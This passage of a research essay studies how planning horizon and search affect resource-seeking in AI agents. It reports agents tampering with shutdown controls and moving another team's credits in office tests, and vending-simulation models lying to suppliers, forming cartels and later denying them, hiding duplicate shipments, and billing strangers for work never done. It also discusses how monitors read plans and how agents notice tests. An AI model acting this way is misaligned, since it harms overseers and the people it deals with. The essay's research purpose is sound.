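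A run lasts 30,000 simulated seconds, and the vehicle makes a decision about every 400 seconds, so the end can be more than 70 decisions away. Yet the search looks only 2.2 stops ahead on average and never more than five. The value function accounts for everything after the last stop searched.

Tao and Wang removed parts of the planner in ten simulated scenarios:

| Change | Fall in sensor survival | 95% interval |
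|---|---|---|
| No search, taking the network's top choice | 1.4 percentage points | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| Search, but with stops proposed at random | 8.8 percentage points | 7.6 to 9.9 |

The options the planner considered thus mattered much more than whether it searched among them. This matches the earlier point that capping search does little if the base policy already proposes the important actions. Search had no measurable benefit with 32 simulated steps per decision. It helped with 128, when most of the simulated steps went beyond the first stop, but increasing the number to 2,048 brought no further measurable gain.

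### Why a shorter horizon can work better

In all these planners, looking further ahead means relying on more predictions. If a model predicts the result of each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets two steps in a row right about 90% of the time and ten in a row only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for their results, that a language model may be right to ignore later positions it can't reliably predict.

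Jiang and colleagues explain why a shorter planning horizon can be better even when the planner searches its model perfectly. Suppose a back road is blocked half the time, but the van software has tried it twice and found it clear both times, so its model predicts that the road is always clear. If the software plans one delivery ahead, this error can spoil one delivery. If it plans a hundred deliveries ahead, the predicted benefit of the road adds up over many deliveries, and the software may give up several deliveries now to move its base nearby.

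Searching for the best plan makes the problem worse. The software compares policies using its estimated model and often picks one whose estimated value is too high because of errors in the model. This overfitting, described earlier, gets worse as γ rises.

Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent loses this way. Let H be the effective horizon over which its performance counts, h the shorter one it uses for planning, and R the largest reward per step. Assume that it has seen the result of each action n times in every situation. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

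loss ≤ R(H − h) + 2Rh² × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

Here S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning horizon. The term R(H − h) is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as h grows. The rest is the loss from errors in the model, which grows at least with the square of h. Raising h from 10 to 100 multiplies this second loss by at least 100, while quadrupling the data only halves it. The best horizon is therefore usually intermediate, and it gets longer as the agent collects more data.

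The formula's shape is more useful than its numbers. With 10 situations, 2 actions and 20 observations of each, the limit it gives is close to or above the largest possible loss at every horizon. But experiments supported the prediction. In 1,000 randomly generated environments where performance was judged at γ = 0.99, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99 on average, and it rose with the amount of data.

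The same trade-off appeared when the planner had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of futures. In a standard planning problem, Jiang and colleagues gave a tree-search algorithm 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures per decision. An intermediate depth always worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of futures. Depth and search effort are therefore separate settings, but greater effort can make it worthwhile to look further ahead.

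Later research built on this result. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) varies the planning horizon according to how inaccurate the agent's model is in each situation. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't see everything that matters.

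When an agent's model of the world is poor, a developer who shortens its planning horizon for safety may lose no performance or even gain some. As the model improves, the horizon that gives the best performance gets longer, and the developer has to give up more performance to keep the horizon short.

### Depth and breadth in language-model agents

Experiments that vary depth and breadth in language-model agents are expensive, and many are too small to show which settings are better. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* tests a planner that records facts from earlier attempts and uses them to simulate future actions. The experiments varied how many steps the planner looked ahead and how many actions it considered at each step. The table gives total reward, with 95% intervals, on one of three household tasks, a crafting game, and a grid of ice with hidden holes.

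| Depth | Actions per step | Household task | Crafting game | Ice grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.5 ± 6.4 | 294 ± 327 | 6 ± 165 |
| 2 | 4 | 19.5 ± 120.7 | 218 ± 249 | 0 (no interval) |
| 3 | 4 | 21.0 ± 228.7 | 119 ± 124 | 32 (no interval) |
| 3 | 2 | 29.3 ± 44.8 | 334 ± 18 | 15 ± 25 |

Most of these results can't be ranked. Two runs scoring 3 and 39 would produce the interval of ±228.7. The designers conclude that a depth of 3 with four actions works best on the ice grid, but that score has no interval, which suggests a single run. In the crafting game, considering two actions did clearly better than considering four at the same depth. That is the only clear gap among about 30 possible comparisons across the five tasks, so it could easily be chance.

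A second experiment on the ice grid supports the firmer conclusion that better knowledge of the grid mattered far more than deeper search. Increasing the depth of Tree-of-Thought, a search method that doesn't learn facts between attempts, from 1 to 5 raised its token use from about 515 to 4,945 per action, but its score barely moved, from −52.3 ± 24.5 to −51.3 ± 2.9. The planner with learned facts scored 4.7 ± 11.7 at depth 1, using slightly fewer tokens than Tree-of-Thought at depth 5. Its score at depth 2 was 8.0 ± 8.6, too close to tell whether the extra step helped.

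Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, compared ways of using a fixed number of tokens on mathematics problems. A model could write many separate answers, which is pure breadth, or keep revising one answer, which is a kind of depth. Their method starts with a wide tree and concentrates on a few promising branches as the tokens run out. The table shows accuracy on the hardest MATH500 benchmark problems. Each method had 30,000 tokens per problem, except for the single answer, which involved no search.

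| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 22.4% | 49.3% | 73.1% |
| Revising one answer | 24.1% | 49.0% | 73.9% |
| Many separate answers | 45.0% | 70.2% | 76.6% |
| Wide, then deep | 44.3% | 71.1% | 80.9% |

Revision produced almost no improvement, while separate answers raised the accuracy of the two smaller models by more than 20 percentage points. These figures are averages of three trials without error bars, so the difference of less than a point between the two best methods for each smaller model is weak evidence that one is better. The much larger gap between separate answers and revision also appeared at smaller token budgets. But revising an answer differs from simulating an action's consequences, so these results are only indirect evidence about lookahead.

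### What a written plan reveals

A safety monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might find a ten-step plan in which step nine is to obtain more computing power. The four-in-a-row results suggest that step nine may not have influenced the agent's choice of step one. Chen and colleagues warn that oversight based on reasoning traces alone may miss what drives a model's behaviour.

The plan could still be dangerous. If it stays in the agent's memory, the agent will eventually reach step nine and may carry it out, despite having given it no weight at the start. A monitor should therefore treat the plan as a possible preview of later actions, even if it is poor evidence of the agent's present motives.

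An agent with a short plan can still have a long horizon, as Tao and Wang's vehicle shows. If a value function like the vehicle's gave high scores to situations in which the agent had more resources, the agent could gather them without simulating how it would use them.

Limiting depth also doesn't keep an agent weak. If the better four-in-a-row players won because of breadth, a developer could have capped their lookahead at one or two plies and still seen their play improve. Greater breadth would also make the agent more likely to find exploits that give an immediate reward.

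Researchers could measure the influence of distant steps more directly by deleting those steps from an agent's written plan, as Chen and colleagues did with moves, and checking whether the agent's first action changes.

Training could change the results of such tests. Chen and colleagues propose rewarding models for using their deep lookahead. They expect this to improve planning and make a model's written reasoning a better guide to what it is doing. It would also give distant consequences more influence over the model's choices, so developers would need to repeat the tests after adopting the proposal.

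## Resource-seeking in tests and long runs of language-model agents

Language-model agents that do office work can sometimes both take money and disable an off switch, neither of which is possible in four-in-a-row. Several groups have tested whether agents will do these things. It is harder to tell from these tests whether planning horizon or search effort is responsible for what the agents do, because almost none of the tests varies either one.

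### Shortcuts in short office tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents seven tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. Each has an official procedure and a shortcut. An agent whose cloud service is running out of credit can scale the service down and request more budget, or it can move credits from another team. An agent with a job to submit can wait its turn or use a more privileged account. In two tasks, a training run or a virtual machine is due to be shut down, and the agent can either save its work and ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls.

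Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table gives the number of shortcut runs in each version, calculated from the overall total and the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

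| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route works (baseline) | 4 |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline, with a vague policy | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
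| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route doesn't work | 37 |

The two versions with a permitted shortcut are the best test of whether agents respond to an instrumental incentive. Removing the benefit cut the rate by 7.6 percentage points, almost to zero, so the agents weren't moving credits or disabling controls regardless of whether it helped. Since policy allowed the shortcut in both versions, this comparison can't show how readily a model will break a rule to get something useful. The last row, where the rate rose 15.7 points over the baseline, is better evidence on that.

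None of these incentives depends on a long planning horizon. A run could last at most 160 messages, and the shortcut helped the agent before the task ended. Moving credits, for example, solves the budget problem almost at once, much like the one-step resource that was worth collecting at a horizon of 2. Tampering with a shutdown that is minutes away also benefits the agent quickly. Making an agent care only about its current task would therefore leave these incentives in place. A horizon much shorter than the task might remove them, but it would also remove the agent's reason to do the task, unless an overseer approved each step as in MONA.

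One task does extend past the end of the session, because an agent working on a support desk can either use an approved handoff queue or hide notes for its future sessions. This task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases, in 960 runs. That is weak evidence that these models seldom break rules to benefit later sessions. A benchmark with more tasks like this would test planning horizon better.

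### What a blocked route changes

By blocking the official route, the researchers strengthened the incentive to take the shortcut, because only the shortcut could then finish the task. They may also have made the agents search more. An agent whose usual method has failed has reason to read more files and try more tools, so it is more likely to find the shortcut. An audit of the 86 cases confirmed a deliberate shortcut in 83, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. The records of the runs are public, so someone could count how many options agents examined before taking the shortcut and test whether that number predicts which agents take it.

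Agents that found the shortcut did not always take it. In the cloud-credit task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 were both 500 credits short after trying the official steps. GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Simple changes to the instructions also helped. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on three tasks, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was unavailable. A policy reminder, a specific rule in the prompt and an approved way to report the problem each cut this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but all three changes worked without changing the agents' horizon or reasoning budget.

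Those reasoning budgets stayed fixed throughout the study, so it can't show the effect of more reasoning. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in scenarios that gave them openings to seek power, including by acquiring resources, and found that decoding settings made little difference. These settings typically control how randomly a model picks its next word, not how many plans it compares, so this result also leaves open how search effort affects resource-seeking. The benchmark records separately whether an agent considered a harmful action and whether it took it, and a study of search effort could do the same.

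### A tendency that rose and fell during training

More training is easy to mistake for a longer planning horizon or more search effort. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, saved at successive points in training. The final stage of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model answers problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and a program checks the answers.

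Every version responded to the same 76 prompts, which covered topics such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

| Point in training | Rate | Prompts out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% | 19 |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% | 29 |
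| Step 200 of training with verifiable rewards | 46.1% | 35 |
| Final model | 11.8% | 9 |

More than half of the rise came before training with verifiable rewards began. The peak is the least reliable figure in the table. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of responses on average but on only 55.26% at step 200, which is little better than chance. They agreed on 88% of the final version's responses.

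The fall from the first version to the last is better supported. The paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the two statistical tests, while its main text gives 0.009 and 0.02, but all four are below the usual threshold of 0.05. A simpler check gives a similar result. Between the first and last versions, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental behaviour and 3 started, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The rate of instrumental behaviour also fell in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last versions.

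The limit on response length could also explain the fall. The researchers capped every response at 1,024 tokens, and reinforcement learning often makes reasoning models write longer responses. If the later versions more often hit the cap before reaching a plan, that alone would lower their scores. Repeating the test with a higher cap would show whether this caused the fall.

The change came from training, which altered the base policy. The planning horizon did not get longer, because each reward depended on a single answer to a single problem both at step 200 and at the end. The model also did no more search when it responded, because every version wrote one response to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, under the same cap. In the trailer model, this corresponds to changing the chance that one random plan includes the trailer, while the horizon T and the number of plans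 n stay the same.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that narrow, checkable tasks give a model little direct incentive to acquire resources. Avoiding shutdown, for example, doesn't make a wrong answer to a mathematics problem right. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks made four open models exploit flawed tasks more often. These findings are compatible, because training on short tasks could make a model pursue a high score on the current task more strongly while making it less likely to write about preserving itself.

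### A simulated year in business

An agent has more reason to invest when its job lasts longer. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could stay coherent over a long run by having them manage a simulated vending machine, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each of these tasks was easy, but a run took more than 20 million tokens and results varied widely. An agent that can't stay coherent for that long is also unlikely to carry out a long scheme for gaining power.

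The AI testing company Andon Labs now runs a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. Its suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Under the instructions, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts, so an agent that follows them has a planning horizon equal to the time left in the year.

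In a competitive mode called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, describes an Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview that included a threat to shut down underperforming agents after a year. If an agent given such a prompt tries hard to stay in business, it may only be following its instructions.

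Much of the misconduct in these runs pays off within days. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old supplier's prices. In another run, after a supplier refused it a discount, it quoted the discounted prices to a competing supplier as if it were already paying them. The competitor matched them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. An agent that planned no further than a single order would have had the same reasons to do these things.

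Other conduct looks more like a bid for market position:

- Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel and steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers, then denied it several simulated months later, as the news site Futurism reported.
- Claude Opus 5 tried to expand beyond the retail business it had been assigned, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).
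- Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

The third case is most similar to collecting the trailer, since control over a rival is useful mainly for what it makes possible later. But Fable 5's written reasoning also described the supply deal as profitable in itself, so a short-sighted agent might have made the same deal for the immediate profit. To detect a long horizon, researchers would need a deal that loses money at first.

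Whether an agent gains from keeping to a price cartel depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose two machines each earn $10 a day while both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15 that day and $5 a day afterwards, once the rival responds. Over T days, keeping the agreement earns 10T and breaking it earns 15 + 5(T − 1), so keeping it earns more only when T is more than 2. A very short-sighted agent would therefore undercut its rival, which is what customers would want. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but in one competition it also broke 11 truces, against 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). An outside observer could only guess which of these actions were far-sighted and which were short-sighted.

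Models given the same goal over the same year also behaved very differently. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of any model in the September comparison, $15,515 on average, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. More search would have made little difference, because it had already found the plan. A short horizon doesn't explain the refusals either, because its goal ran to the end of the year. It most likely refused because training had changed what it was willing to do, although its opponents also differed from those Opus 5 had faced.

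### Longer jobs and longer horizons

People will probably give agents longer jobs as agents become able to finish them. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the best public models had task time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

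A model with a 27-hour task time horizon completes half of all 27-hour programming jobs, but this doesn't mean that it plans 27 hours ahead. Two models could have the same horizon even if one stops when the program works and the other also stores a password that could be useful in later jobs. Only the second acts as though it has a goal beyond the job. METR's figures are better read as a forecast of how much work people will hand over at once, and so of how many chances an agent will have to do something its user didn't want.

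### What else changes when a run gets longer

Those extra chances can look like the effect of a longer planning horizon. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), lists 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks it compares. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on each turn, regardless of the run's length. It will misbehave at least once in 16% of 175-turn runs and 86% of 2,000-turn runs, even if its planning horizon and thinking per turn are the same in both.

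Counting misconduct per opportunity removes some of this effect. In a set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but Andon Labs found that the share of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high for Fable 5.

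Even a rate per opportunity can mislead, because later opportunities differ from earlier ones. By the sixth month, an agent knows its suppliers and has notes on what worked. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. After that, each new duplicate took less thought than the first, and several concealments might result from one decision. Some agents also go bankrupt early, so those still running in the later months are mostly the more competent ones.

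Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. The worst conduct followed a failed method, as it often did in the office tasks. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

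Raising the reasoning setting in a long run affects an agent's memory as well as its search. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens at maximum effort as at high effort, and its memory needed compacting more than twice as often. Compacting replaces older text with a shorter version to make room for more. An agent that thinks more may therefore remember less of its past, including promises it made and rules it read at the start.

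Agents may also realize that they are in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected all year that it was in a test and recalled the paper describing the test. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished twelfth. The earlier Fable 5 had similar suspicions but reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. So we can't assume that test awareness makes an agent look better than it is. A longer run or a larger reasoning budget gives an agent more time to notice that it is in a test.

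Monitoring real deployments avoids the artificial setting but not the other problems. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes monitoring seven real vending machines, run by six models for more than 500 users, for signs of power-seeking and deception. Such monitoring can catch an incident, but researchers could rarely identify the cause from the logs alone. If an agent started hoarding cash in its sixth month, the cause might be greater concern for the future, more reasoning, a new opportunity or a change in its customers.

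### An experiment that would separate them

No published study appears to vary both run length and reasoning effort and report how often agents seek resources. Andon Labs came close when it ran Fable 5 for the same simulated year at every reasoning effort, but it reported only the earnings at each setting. Experiments that vary effort alone have mostly used short tasks.

The vending simulation could fill the gap with four groups of agents. Researchers would tell half the agents that their balance counts after 30 days and the other half that it counts after 365, then compare only the first 30 days of every run. That way, the agents with the longer goal would not have more days of opportunity than the others.

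Within each half, some agents would draft 2 plans each morning and others 20, and each would carry out the plan it judged best. The number of plans measures search more cleanly than a reasoning setting does. The researchers would compact memory on the same days in every run to keep it equal, and would cap the number of emails and orders per day.

Each agent would then meet three opportunities:

- **A permitted investment.** A supply contract costs $200 and adds $2 a day to profits. It loses $140 over 30 days and gains $530 over a year. If the agents with the year-long goal don't buy it more often, changing the date didn't change their planning horizon, and the rest of the comparison means little.
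- **A forbidden investment.** The terms are the same, but the contract cuts off a rival's supplies, which company policy prohibits.
- **A quick dishonest gain.** A supplier sends a shipment twice by mistake, and the agent can keep the extra goods without paying.

If the horizon matters as in the trailer model, the year-long goal should make agents sign the forbidden contract more often but have little effect on how often they keep the extra shipment. If search matters, drafting 20 plans should make both more common, at least when the option isn't obvious from the start. The forbidden contract might become common only among agents that have the year-long goal and also draft 20 plans. Limiting either the horizon or the search would then be enough to prevent this, as in the first version of the trailer model. The researchers should also record whether agents considered the options they didn't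 take, because an agent that never thought of the contract is different from one that turned it down.

Final balances would be a poor substitute for these counts, because an agent can rank first by doing very little. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money and that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales.

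The experiment would cost a little over $2,000, plus the cost of drafting the extra plans. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% between two groups takes about 62 runs in each, or 248 runs for all four. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in fees, so each 30-day run would cost around $9. Testing whether horizon and search strengthen each other's effects would take several times as many runs. The researchers could also let some of the agents with the year-long goal continue to day 365. Comparing their later months with their first would show how much misconduct a longer run adds when the agent's goal and its daily number of plans stay the same.
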